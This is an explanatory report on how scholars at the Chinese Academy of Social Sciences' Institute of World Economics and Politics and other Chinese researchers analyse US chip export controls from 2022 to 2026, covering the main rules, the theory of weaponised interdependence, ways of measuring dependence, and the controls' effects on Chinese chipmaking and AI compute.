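# The CASS Institute of World Economics and Politics on US Chip Export Controls and Technology Decoupling

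## The institute and the US chip controls since 2022

The Institute of World Economics and Politics (IWEP), part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), is a research institute in Beijing that studies the world economy and international relations. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, largely to hold back Chinese AI with military uses. IWEP's economists and political scientists have written about these controls from the Chinese side. Much of their writing concerns decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment or technology links between two economies. The institute's closeness to the Chinese government makes its work both interesting and hard to interpret.

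### An institute inside the state

CASS was founded in 1977 and is under the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the World Economic Forum's *Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS)* profile. IWEP is one of its many institutes. An undated directory entry from EDGE Funders, a network of grant-makers, lists seven research departments at IWEP and subjects ranging from trade, finance and forecasting to international politics and strategy. The institute has also had a national security research office. This range matters here because trade economists tend to focus on the economic costs of chip controls, while security scholars tend to focus on their purpose.

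Another undated profile, the World Economic Forum's *Zhang Yuyan*, lists the economist Zhang Yuyan as IWEP's director. It also lists Zhang as a member of a Foreign Ministry advisory group for international economics and finance and of the Commerce Ministry's advisory committee for economic and trade policy. Those two ministries handle most of the chip dispute for China, so the institute has had direct ways to advise them, and any advice given this way need not be published.

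A staff page at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences gives some idea of the work CASS scholars do privately for officials. It describes a scholar at a sister institute of IWEP who has worked on projects for the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, the National Security Commission and several ministries. The scholar has won CASS awards for submitting internal information more than ten times, and the page presents central leaders' written comments on the scholar's reports as an achievement. IWEP researchers work for the same academy and presumably face similar incentives, so outsiders may never see some of their most candid work on export controls.

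IWEP still publishes a lot. It runs *World Economics and Politics* (世界经济与政治), a Chinese journal of international relations. With the China Society of World Economy, of which Zhang is also president, it runs *World Economy*, which the database vendor Oriprobe lists as *The Journal of World Economy*. Its *International Economic Review* focuses more on policy. In 1993 the institute launched *China & World Economy*, an English journal for foreign readers, which is published every two months and uses anonymous peer review. IWEP scholars also write two annual "yellow books", one on the world economy and one on international politics and security, which review the past year and look ahead to the next.

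A journal article is the best place to find a full argument, with its assumptions and evidence open to checking. But *World Economics and Politics* tells prospective authors that it keeps to "correct" ideological guidance. It also invites papers from scholars in China and abroad, so an article there may be linked to IWEP only through the journal unless its author works at the institute. A policy report that the institute itself issues comes closest to an institutional position. Individual scholars write the chapters of the yellow books, so a chapter on technology policy is better evidence of its author's view than of the whole institute's.

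Signed commentaries are written more quickly and argued more loosely. They show which position a scholar will defend in public at the time, often in a state newspaper whose editors must also be satisfied. Press quotations carry the least weight because the reporter chooses the sentence. In June 2026 the Global Times covered new US guidance in an article that CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, republished as *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026). The article quoted Zhou Mi of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, who predicted that restrictions would hurt American firms and speed up Chinese technology. Zhou does not work at IWEP, but many other commentators could have said the same thing.

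The official position is a useful baseline for judging what IWEP scholars write. On 17 November 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and disrupting global supply chains, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). An IWEP scholar who writes the same thing may well believe it, but repeating the official position carries no risk, so it is weak evidence of what the scholar thinks. A scholar who concedes that the controls hurt, or who criticises part of China's response, takes some risk, and such passages deserve more weight. Because public dissent is constrained, silence on a point does not imply agreement.

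### Why chips matter and how US law reaches them

Training a large AI model consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying large grids of numbers. A US rule of January 2025 set a threshold for AI models at 10^26 computing operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. A leading Nvidia chip of the H100 or H200 generation performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, one such chip would take about 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 of them would take about four months. Older chips can do the same arithmetic, but the developer needs many more of them, uses more electricity and loses more time moving data between them. This is why compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, has drawn interest as something a government might ration.

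*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the newest rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the security case for the controls. Officials worry that advanced AI models could support military and intelligence work, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The same models also have many civilian uses, and much of the argument over the controls arises because nobody can sell a chip for only one purpose.

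The controls rely heavily on two legal tools. One is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled items without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) summarises the act as allowing the department to list foreign persons it judges a threat to US national security or foreign policy, and to restrict exports, re-exports and transfers to them. Suppliers can still apply for a licence, so a listing is not quite a ban, though for many listed companies officials start by presuming they will refuse.

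The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. This closes much of the gap that a list binding only exporters in the United States would leave, since factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips. For example, a Chinese company might design an AI chip and order it from a Taiwanese foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, in this case with American machines. If the Chinese designer is on the Entity List with a "footnote 4" marking, the foundry needs a US licence before it can ship the finished chips, even though neither company is American. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes this treatment for two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all. Chinese officials are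 referring to this reach when they complain of "long-arm jurisdiction".

### From October 2022 to the AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few security-related technologies, with other trade left open. It introduced the first major controls on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department required licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The department also limited the help Americans could give to Chinese chip factories.

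Nvidia responded by slightly altering its chips for the Chinese market so that they stayed under the 2022 limits. On 17 October 2023 the department changed the technical test to cover these chips, and extended licence requirements to more countries through which chips might reach China. The revised test uses "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. On 2 December 2024 the department introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, along with further equipment controls and 140 additions to the Entity List.

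A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, a much wider scheme that would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights (the learned numerical settings) of the most powerful closed AI models. That scope was hard to reconcile with the idea of a "small yard" of controls. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. Formal repeal took another eighteen months. The law firm sees a long trend towards tighter controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". Policy became more uneven from this point.

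### Bargaining and loosening, 2025 to early 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring export licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the 2023 limits. In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all.

The next major rule, the affiliates rule, was published on 30 September 2025 and extended the restrictions to firms owned 50% or more by listed companies. Previously, a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that was not itself on the list. The Wire China estimated that the rule covered more than 20,000 additional companies. Industry's objections were mostly practical. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology firms quoted in Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025), warned that American firms would be "chasing ownership records" while the government was urging them to move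 faster on AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the affiliates rule for a year in November 2025, soon after it took effect, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Beijing also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US entities by two months, a step that Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) tied to the latest round of trade talks. As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule has not been repealed but is still suspended, and it increasingly looks like something to bargain with.

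The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and chips of similar or lower performance. The rule sets heavy conditions, requiring exporters to certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones and limiting shipments of a product to China to half of those to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

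Permission to apply for a licence did not lead to sales, at least at first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them, according to the report that CCPIT republished. By that spring, Beijing as well as Washington was restricting the trade.

### The tightening of 2026

The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so, oddly, a Chinese firm might get an H200 more easily in Shanghai than in Malaysia. Enforcement abroad had been lax, but on 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for advanced chips going to overseas units of Chinese companies. Reuters cited a single anonymous industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone out during the preceding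 year. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

It left renting untouched too. A Chinese developer does not need to own a chip if a data centre in another country will run the computation and send back the result. The rule that the department filed on 16 November 2026, in force since 19 November, goes after this. The department's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order now prescribes for AI in US regulations.)

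Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked sites, which is about 760 H200s by Nvidia's published specifications. A cluster of that size would take more than four years to complete the 10^26-operation training run described earlier, so the threshold allows modest commercial use but very little frontier training. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users, are exempt.

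The rule does several other things at once:

- It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, with an exemption for US-owned companies that meet reporting conditions.
- It narrows the ways in which foundries can show that a chip made for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls.
- It formally repeals the AI diffusion rule, while keeping the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

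Public comment runs until 19 January 2027, and the text may change. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable", so litigation or revision is plausible. A week after filing the rule, the department added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers.

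Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on 2 December 2026, examines where the chip controls could lead. They describe two camps in Washington. One thinks that controls should tighten because AI may soon build its own successors, which makes the US lead in compute most valuable now. The other, which includes Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, thinks tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance and lose the US the leverage it has from selling to China. Goujon and Reynolds model both approaches by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

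If Washington bargains and lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers, the US advantage peaks at seven to one in 2027. By 2030 it falls to five to one or three to one, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. If Washington instead enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the advantage reaches twelve to one in 2027. By 2030 it is seventeen to one if Chinese production disappoints and five to one if it goes well. These are scenario estimates, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but in these scenarios strict controls make a much larger difference by 2030 if Chinese production disappoints than if it goes well.

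Goujon and Reynolds expect fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in influence among White House advisers to keep Washington somewhere between the two courses. They expect Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance regardless.

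## How IWEP scholars explain the controls

Chinese scholars had most of an explanation for the chip controls before the first major ones appeared in October 2022. Early in 2021 Xu Xiujun, a research fellow at IWEP, published an essay on internet governance, which Jeff Ding translated in ChinAI's *Weaponized Interdependence in Chinese cyberstrategy discussions* (2021). Xu wrote that information had gathered at a few "central nodes", although many scholars had expected globalisation to disperse it and flatten the world. According to Xu, a country that holds a node can watch what passes through it and block other countries from using it.

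Xu's example is SWIFT, the messaging system that some 11,000 financial institutions use to arrange payments. The countries that control it can trace transactions and punish a country by cutting off its access. The essay discusses finance and the internet rather than chip controls, but the controls later fitted its general theory.

Ding points out that Xu essentially restates Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's argument in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They call the two powers the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect", and argue that a state needs both legal jurisdiction over the node and domestic institutions that can make use of it. The core of the explanation therefore comes from American political science, and a reader can accept it without accepting any of Beijing's claims about American motives.

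Chips meet both conditions. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares today's controls with those of the Cold War, American companies dominate chip design software and manufacturing equipment, so American rules also affect what Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can export. These parts of the supply chain are chokepoints, which have so few suppliers that whoever controls one can stop the rest of the chain. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States jurisdiction, and the Commerce Department already had a licensing system for applying the rule.

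### Network power and its justification

Several Chinese scholars outside IWEP have developed this idea as "network power", the power a state gains from a central position in networks of trade, finance or technology on which others depend. In *Network Power and US-Led Multilateral Export Control Cooperation*, Pan Rui and Xie Chen of Fudan University use it to explain why Washington imposes export controls and how it gets other countries to join in. They argue that a leading state has a motive to slow the spread of its technology because it loses its central position as the technology spreads. But controls fail if the target can buy elsewhere, so Washington uses its position to reward or penalise third countries until cooperating suits them better than the exports they would give up. Pan and Xie add that this works less well on countries that depend less on the United States.

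Fu Qing (2024) of Shandong University, writing in IWEP's journal *World Economics and Politics*, thinks a dominant state has more options than watching and blocking. Fu argues that it can lock a target in, exclude it or block it, depending on how threatening it finds the target and how central the target is. If so, China's central place in manufacturing would affect how Washington treats it, but Fu's cases come from finance and energy, so applying the argument to chips is an inference.

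A state that restricts exports also needs a justification that other countries will accept. Two Chinese economists address this in *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*. They divide technology power into three kinds, following Ren Lin (2013) and Huang Rihan and colleagues (2022). Technological power is a country's comparative advantage in technology. Institutional power is its influence over technical standards, negotiating agendas and international rules. Interpretative power is its ability to make its conduct look legitimate, for instance by spreading the idea of "fair trade".

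In these terms, refusing a chip licence uses technological power, getting allies to adopt a common rule uses institutional power, and appealing to national security uses interpretative power. The two economists place "small yard, high fence" under the contest for technological power. The phrase seems to belong under interpretative power too, since American officials used it to assure allies that most trade would continue. Ren made this division nine years before the October 2022 controls, and it was the two economists who applied it to them.

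In *Alliances and Hubs*, Tang Xinhua (2023) of Tsinghua University is blunter about the security language. Tang thinks the term "economic security", which the G7 governments adopted at their May 2023 summit, hides an effort to turn supplier networks into hierarchies and weaken China's technological and economic ties with its neighbours.

Xu's later work is less gloomy. In *The Political Economy of Institutional Opening and "Re-globalisation"*, Xu (2024) expects a possibly long period in which countries rewrite global rules and reorganise the division of labour, but treats this as a new stage of globalisation rather than its end. Openness remains central to the argument. Xu evidently sees interdependence as a weapon but still wants more of it, on better terms.

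These arguments explain much more about how Washington can restrict chips than about why it chose to. A government that feared Chinese military AI would use the same chokepoints and give the same public reason as one that wanted to hold back China's economy.

### Measuring dependence

Nearly every country depends on foreigners for something, so the network argument requires a way to tell a dangerous dependence from an ordinary one. A common starting point is a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. If, hypothetically, three countries supplied China with a component, with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, the index would be 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665. Four equal suppliers would give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a single supplier would give 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal suppliers, which is about 1.5 in the three-country example and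 4 in the even market.

The index does not account for how long it would take to develop a substitute. A score of 0.665 would be a nuisance if Chinese factories could make the component themselves within three months, but even 0.25 could be dangerous if a substitute would take ten years to build. The index also treats the suppliers as independent of one another. If the four equal suppliers all used the same American machines, one licensing office in Washington could stop all of them, and the relevant score would be closer to 1.

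Chen Shaofeng (2023) of Peking University argues in *The Weaponisation and Counter-Weaponisation of Commodity Trade between States* that cutting off goods succeeds only when there are few substitutes, dependence is lopsided, the government and its companies cooperate closely, and alliances are firm. A concentration index roughly measures how lopsided the dependence is, but not whether companies and allies will cooperate.

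*International Embargo Alliances, Supply Chain Disruption Risk and China's Macroeconomic Vulnerability*, by Cui Lianbiao, Weng Shimei, Mo Jianlei and colleagues (2022), is the only paper here that estimates the effects of a chip embargo. It uses a model of the world economy with 13 regions and 12 sectors. An embargo by the United States alone had a limited effect on China, while one that included South Korea and others did significant damage. With no chip imports at all, China's GDP fell by 0.49% that year and its exports by 8.02%. The GDP figure looks low for a total cut-off. Models of this type usually let companies switch between inputs fairly smoothly, which they can't do at a real chokepoint.

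Another approach, described in an economist's summary published by Peking University, uses Chinese customs records to try to identify the inputs to each of about 5,000 products. An import counts as "key" if China cannot yet make it, as with lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), or if foreign suppliers have a clear advantage in cost, scale or quality, as with soybeans. An export counts as exposed if it needs any key import, and its exposure rises with the number of different key imports it needs.

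The number of exposed exports fell from 3,129 in 2002–2006 to 2,811 in 2012–2016, with aircraft, cars and electronics the most exposed. This suggests China was becoming somewhat less dependent well before the chip controls. But the count weights lithography machines and soybeans equally, so it could fall for years while a country's most important dependency remained.

In *Great-Power Strategic Competition, Networked Interdependence and Structural Power in Global Value Chains* (2023), Wang Jinbo, who works at a different CASS institute, measured countries' positions in the whole network of value chains. Wang found that China had become more central, but the division between core and periphery remained, and the United States still scored highly as an intermediary between other countries. Wang also found that US–China rivalry was associated with a weaker core–periphery division. If the rivalry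 caused this, Washington may be weakening its network power by using it.

Even a whole-economy map is too coarse for studying chips. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, treat the industry as four linked networks and ask how a state's position in one creates opportunities or weaknesses in another. This approach seems to suit the theory better, because the United States leads in design software while Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips.

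### The size of the yard

Many Chinese scholars say that the "small yard" keeps growing, and that its growth shows that the United States intends to contain China. These two claims need different evidence, and it is fair to consider the American case before judging either.

China has a policy of military-civil fusion, under which its armed forces and civilian companies share technology, information and resources. A buyer's civilian status therefore gives officials in Washington little assurance that the Chinese military won't benefit from a sale. Nobody knows how much military advantage advanced AI will bring, but a government that waits for proof may act too late. According to the editor's note to Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* (2026), supporters of tighter controls think it prudent to limit China's access even at clear and mounting economic cost.

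A government with this fixed purpose would still have to widen its rules, and most of the later additions made sense if the original restriction did. The 2023 revision covered the chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay under the first limits. It also extended licensing to 43 more countries, including some where chip trade had been small and then suddenly rose. Before the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory, Chinese companies could buy it in huge volumes because the earlier rules had focused on processors.

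Liu Zhikuo and Lu Jingjing (2025) of Fudan University, in *The Framework and Operational Mechanisms of the U.S. Sanctions Lists against China*, counted 30 Chinese entities on the Entity List in 2009, 155 in 2017, 207 in 2018 and 1,015 by December 2024. They call the growth gentle before 2018 and rapid afterwards. That is right in absolute terms, since the list gained about 16 Chinese names a year from 2009 to 2017 and about 135 a year from 2018 to 2024. In percentage terms, growth rose only from roughly 23% a year to roughly 30%, because the list started with so few Chinese names.

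Liu and Lu found 560 mainland companies among the listed entities, which can also be universities, research institutes or people. The companies cluster in technology services, electronics, software, wholesale trade and research. Triolo's figure of over a thousand Chinese firms added since 2022 is hard to reconcile with this count, unless his figure includes other lists or many later additions.

The number of names is also a poor measure of how much trade the controls cover. The affiliates rule, now suspended, would have covered thousands of companies without adding any names. Not all the listings concern chips. Washington listed some Chinese organisations for helping Iran's military or supplying Russia, others for their part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs, and six aerospace firms after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

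Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, objects mainly to how loosely Washington defined the "yard" of technologies to be protected. American officials called advanced computing, biotechnology and green technology matters of national security, which Triolo takes to cover entire supply chains, from chips to batteries and wind turbines. But an official's statement that a technology matters to security does not put it under a strict export control, and Triolo does not distinguish between the two.

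The complaint about the word "advanced" is more convincing. The October 2022 rules set the threshold for processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation of manufacturing, when the leading factories had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer generations). Triolo says Chinese chipmakers have since moved past the 2022 thresholds, and he wants Washington to redraw the line at 3 or 2 nanometres. Factories learn to make 7-nanometre chips by making 14-nanometre ones, so a government trying to stop 7-nanometre production might reasonably restrict both. But the "small yard" of restricted technologies is no longer very small if it includes the steps leading to the frontier as well as the frontier itself.

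The two Chinese economists who use Ren's division cite a standard from a 2019 work by Sacks for what belongs in the yard. A technology should be closely tied to military use, relatively scarce in China, and one in which the United States is at the frontier. By that standard, the yard should shrink whenever China catches up, but Washington has no routine process for shrinking it. It has sometimes loosened the rules, as with the H200 in January 2026, but through bargaining and changes of mind. The yard grew fairly steadily from 2022 to 2024 and has both grown and shrunk since.

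### Growth and intent

Triolo then argues that the controls "appear to be mostly, if not entirely, designed" to slow China's economic development. Triolo reasons that China mainly wants AI for its economy, and plans to spread it through 90% of the economy by 2030, so restrictions on AI chips chiefly hurt economic growth. This argument infers a purpose from an effect. Liu and Lu similarly infer from their counts that Washington wants to preserve its economic hegemony, but data on whom it listed and when can't establish why it did so.

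The statements and actions of American officials and legislators are better evidence of intent. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted as large a lead as possible in key technologies, which is a broader aim than denying China particular weapons. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites studies finding that the Biden administration expanded the controls partly to impede China's self-reliance through companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Congress has debated cutting China off from all American chip technology, out of economic concern that China could dominate older chips. Blaine Luetkemeyer, a member of the House committee on China, said, "We've got to stop everything going to China."

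Others in Washington tried to keep the controls narrow. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a former Biden official describes fighting daily to do so against pressure from the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies. The November 2026 rule on remote access exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggests the aim was not to hold back China's consumer economy.

Another explanation for the growth comes from the Cold War. The United States and its allies set out to restrict a narrow range of strategic technology, but the range widened because Soviet civilian and military industry overlapped, because Washington used the controls to punish unrelated Soviet behaviour, and because politicians attacked officials for leaving gaps. By the 1980s the Defense Department was insisting on controls for ordinary personal computers. All three pressures exist again today. The precedent shows that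 a yard can grow without anyone planning it, but it is awkward for Washington to rely on, since the United States was then openly trying to contain the Soviet Union.

Gu Bin (2025), in *International Economic Law and the Overextension of National Security*, proposes a legal test that helps with individual cases. Under it, international bodies would generally respect a state's judgement of its own security, but require it to show a reasonable link between the danger and the measure. Gu believes Washington means to lock China out of high technology, but the test does not depend on that belief. Controls on high-bandwidth memory would probably pass, because large AI systems need it. The case for listing the Chinese memory maker YMTC looks weaker, because according to Triolo, the most plausible reason in the listing document was that YMTC might supply memory for Huawei's consumer devices, such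 as smartphones.

Much of the disagreement may persist even if both governments are sincere. In a security dilemma, each state takes steps to protect itself that the other sees as preparation for an attack. Tan (2026), in *China's economic security growth model and implications for the US-China security dilemma*, argues that tensions in China's security-centred growth strategy could deepen the problem. Washington then sees Chinese self-reliance as a reason to tighten controls, which Beijing takes as proof that it was right to seek self-reliance.

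## Effects on Chinese chips and AI

Chinese experts hope the chip controls will bring "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration" (短期承压, 长期加速). Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) record this slogan in *Semiconductors*, a survey of Chinese-language writing for the Institut Montaigne, a think tank in Paris. The slogan combines several claims that need not all be true. The controls may hurt Chinese firms at first, and may or may not go on hurting them for years. They may also speed up domestic substitution, the replacement of imported chips, tools or software with Chinese ones. The same rule could hurt a chip factory and help the Chinese toolmaker that wins its orders.

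The chokepoint theory that Xu Xiujun set out at IWEP implies that the controls should hurt China until it has substitutes, but does not predict when that will be. Economists at Peking University and industry analysts who talk to the state-run Global Times have tried to work that out. None of those discussed here works at IWEP, so their views reflect the wider Chinese debate rather than the institute's position. They may also be less confident than they sound, since Duchâtel and colleagues suspect that Chinese experts hide their doubts from foreigners.

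### Chipmaking without the best tools

The harm is clearest for the most advanced chips. *Running on Ice*, published by Rhodium Group soon after October 2022, called the controls a powerful brake on China's most advanced chipmaking. Chinese factories can make some finer chips on older lithography machines by exposing each layer several times, but every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026), a Global Times article, the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang still names the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck. The Global Times is a state newspaper, so it has little reason to report this weakness unless it is hard to deny.

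According to Duchâtel and colleagues, chips are also the only one of the ten priority fields in Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan, in which China missed its targets. They report that some people take this as proof that the restrictions work, while others think China is merely late. The missed targets are weak evidence for either view, because the planners may just have set them too high.

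The case for acceleration starts from a problem Chinese toolmakers had before the controls. A factory that can buy a proven American machine has little reason to try an unproven Chinese one, so the Chinese toolmaker never gets the production experience it needs to improve. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, wants Chinese chip companies to buy from and sell to one another until they form a closed domestic supply chain. Lu thinks US controls make that choice easier.

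He Pengyu, also of Peking University, argues in *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.* (2025) that Washington concentrated on advanced chips and left China room to expand in older ones. These go into cars, appliances and machinery, and make up about 70% of the chips the world uses. Chinese-owned firms made only 5% of the world's chips in 2020, so Washington had little reason to worry about them. He Pengyu cites Japan as a precedent, because its firms learned to make chips cheaply and in bulk for pocket calculators and by 1986 dominated the world market for memory chips. Japan is a good precedent for learning through volume, but China now faces a difficulty that Japan did not, because its firms are refused the machines for making the next generation of chips.

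From 2018 to 2024, revenue rose by 156% in Chinese chip design, 144% in manufacturing and 43% in packaging and testing, according to Caixin Global's *China's chip strategy for the AI era* (2025). That is about 17%, 16% and 6% a year. SMIC had monthly capacity equivalent to about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. But a factory could double both its revenue and its capacity without getting any closer to making the chips that train large AI models.

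The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from that of Chinese state support. Beijing has put more than $200 billion into chip self-sufficiency, according to NPR (2025), and the Berlin research institute MERICS finds in *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* that chips get heavier state support than any other layer of AI technology. The government also guarantees demand. In November 2025 it began requiring state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and ordered those less than 30% complete to remove any foreign ones. Some of this support is a response to the controls, so they are partly responsible for the result. But speeding up growth with subsidies is expensive, and the money might have done more elsewhere.

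The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, judges in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls disrupted China's access to leading-edge chips and equipment but clearly accelerated its drive for self-reliance. Duchâtel and colleagues, however, report that Chinese analysts expect Beijing to hold the same course even if Washington relaxes the rules. If China would have built the same industry anyway, the controls can have changed only the pace. Caixin Global dates the turn to self-reliance to 1999, more than two decades before the October 2022 controls.

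### What export figures can show

Shao Xinzhe, Jiang Fan and Chen Lihua (2025), of Peking University and the National University of Singapore, estimate early and later harm in *The Long- and Short-term Effects of Entity-list Sanctions*. They use difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change after an event that affects only one of them. Suppose export growth fell from 8% to 3% a year in sanctioned industries and from 6% to 5% elsewhere. Growth slowed by 5 percentage points in the sanctioned industries and 1 point in the others, so the estimated effect of the sanctions would be the difference, 4 points. This method works only if growth in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sanctions.

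Shao, Jiang and Chen use UN trade records for 1,267 categories of Chinese exports from 2015 to 2023 to estimate how the US listing of Huawei in May 2019 affected export growth. They treat 2019 as the short run and 2021–2023 as the long run, and leave out 2020 because the pandemic distorted trade. They estimate an effect of −0.093 in the short run and −0.067 in the long run, both statistically significant at the 5% level. They rescaled their variables, so these figures are not percentage points. When they repeated the analysis as if the listing had happened one or two years earlier, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that the slowdown began before the listing.

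They conclude that the harm weakened over time, and they credit government help and China's dense clusters of suppliers. But they do not test whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. The estimates are 0.026 apart, and their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty due to chance, are 0.045 and 0.032. The difference would be statistically significant only if the errors in the two estimates had an almost perfect positive correlation.

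The results on government help raise another doubt. When Shao, Jiang and Chen add their measure of it, the long-run effect becomes −0.123 and the short-run effect −0.100, so the harm is now greater in the long run. Government help hiding the harm does not seem to fully explain this, because by the paper's coefficients the help offsets only about 0.015 of the long-run effect. That leaves a long-run effect of about −0.108, still slightly worse than the short-run effect after the same adjustment.

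Even if the harm to growth did weaken, exports would not have recovered. A product whose exports grow 9 percentage points more slowly than its peers' for one year, and then 7 points more slowly for three years, ends up about a quarter behind and would have to grow faster than its peers to catch up. The paper does find better long-run growth for products from research-heavy industries, which may be its best evidence for acceleration.

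A bigger problem is that Shao, Jiang and Chen count a whole product category as sanctioned if it belongs to one of ten priority manufacturing fields, even though the Entity List names organisations. These fields include farm machinery, ships and electric cars as well as information technology. A boom in electric-car exports would therefore look like resilience to the Entity List.

No study of exports could settle how the controls affected Chinese AI. A Huawei processor installed in a data centre in Inner Mongolia never appears in China's export figures, and a Chinese developer who rents compute in Malaysia imports nothing that customs officers can count. The paper also covers the wrong dates for this question. The October 2022 controls fall in the middle of its long-run period, and its data end a year before the controls on high-bandwidth memory and the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek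 in January 2025.

### Short of chips, close on models

The opposing case is that China remains short of compute, however good its models are. McGuire (2025) testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the best US AI chips are about five times better than China's best, and that there are far more of them. At that ratio, a Chinese developer would need about 50,000 domestic chips to match 10,000 US ones, plus the extra electricity and wiring. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. This compares one site in each country rather than national totals, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the choice of sites.

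The shortage affects training AI models more than running finished ones, which is known as inference. Inference splits into many separate requests, each of which needs only a few chips. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for months, so slow connections or frequent faults hold up all of them. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, quoted in the Global Times's *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), says that chips from Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon can already do many inference tasks, but that moving the training of flagship models onto domestic hardware is much harder. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Huawei chips to answer live requests, which fits this account.

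Chinese companies also depend on American chips that they already own. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in one quarter of 2026, and said in November that it had stopped. Chen thinks existing stocks of the H20 and H200 can sustain current operations for another six to twelve months. Companies would run into trouble when they need bigger clusters for the next generation of models.

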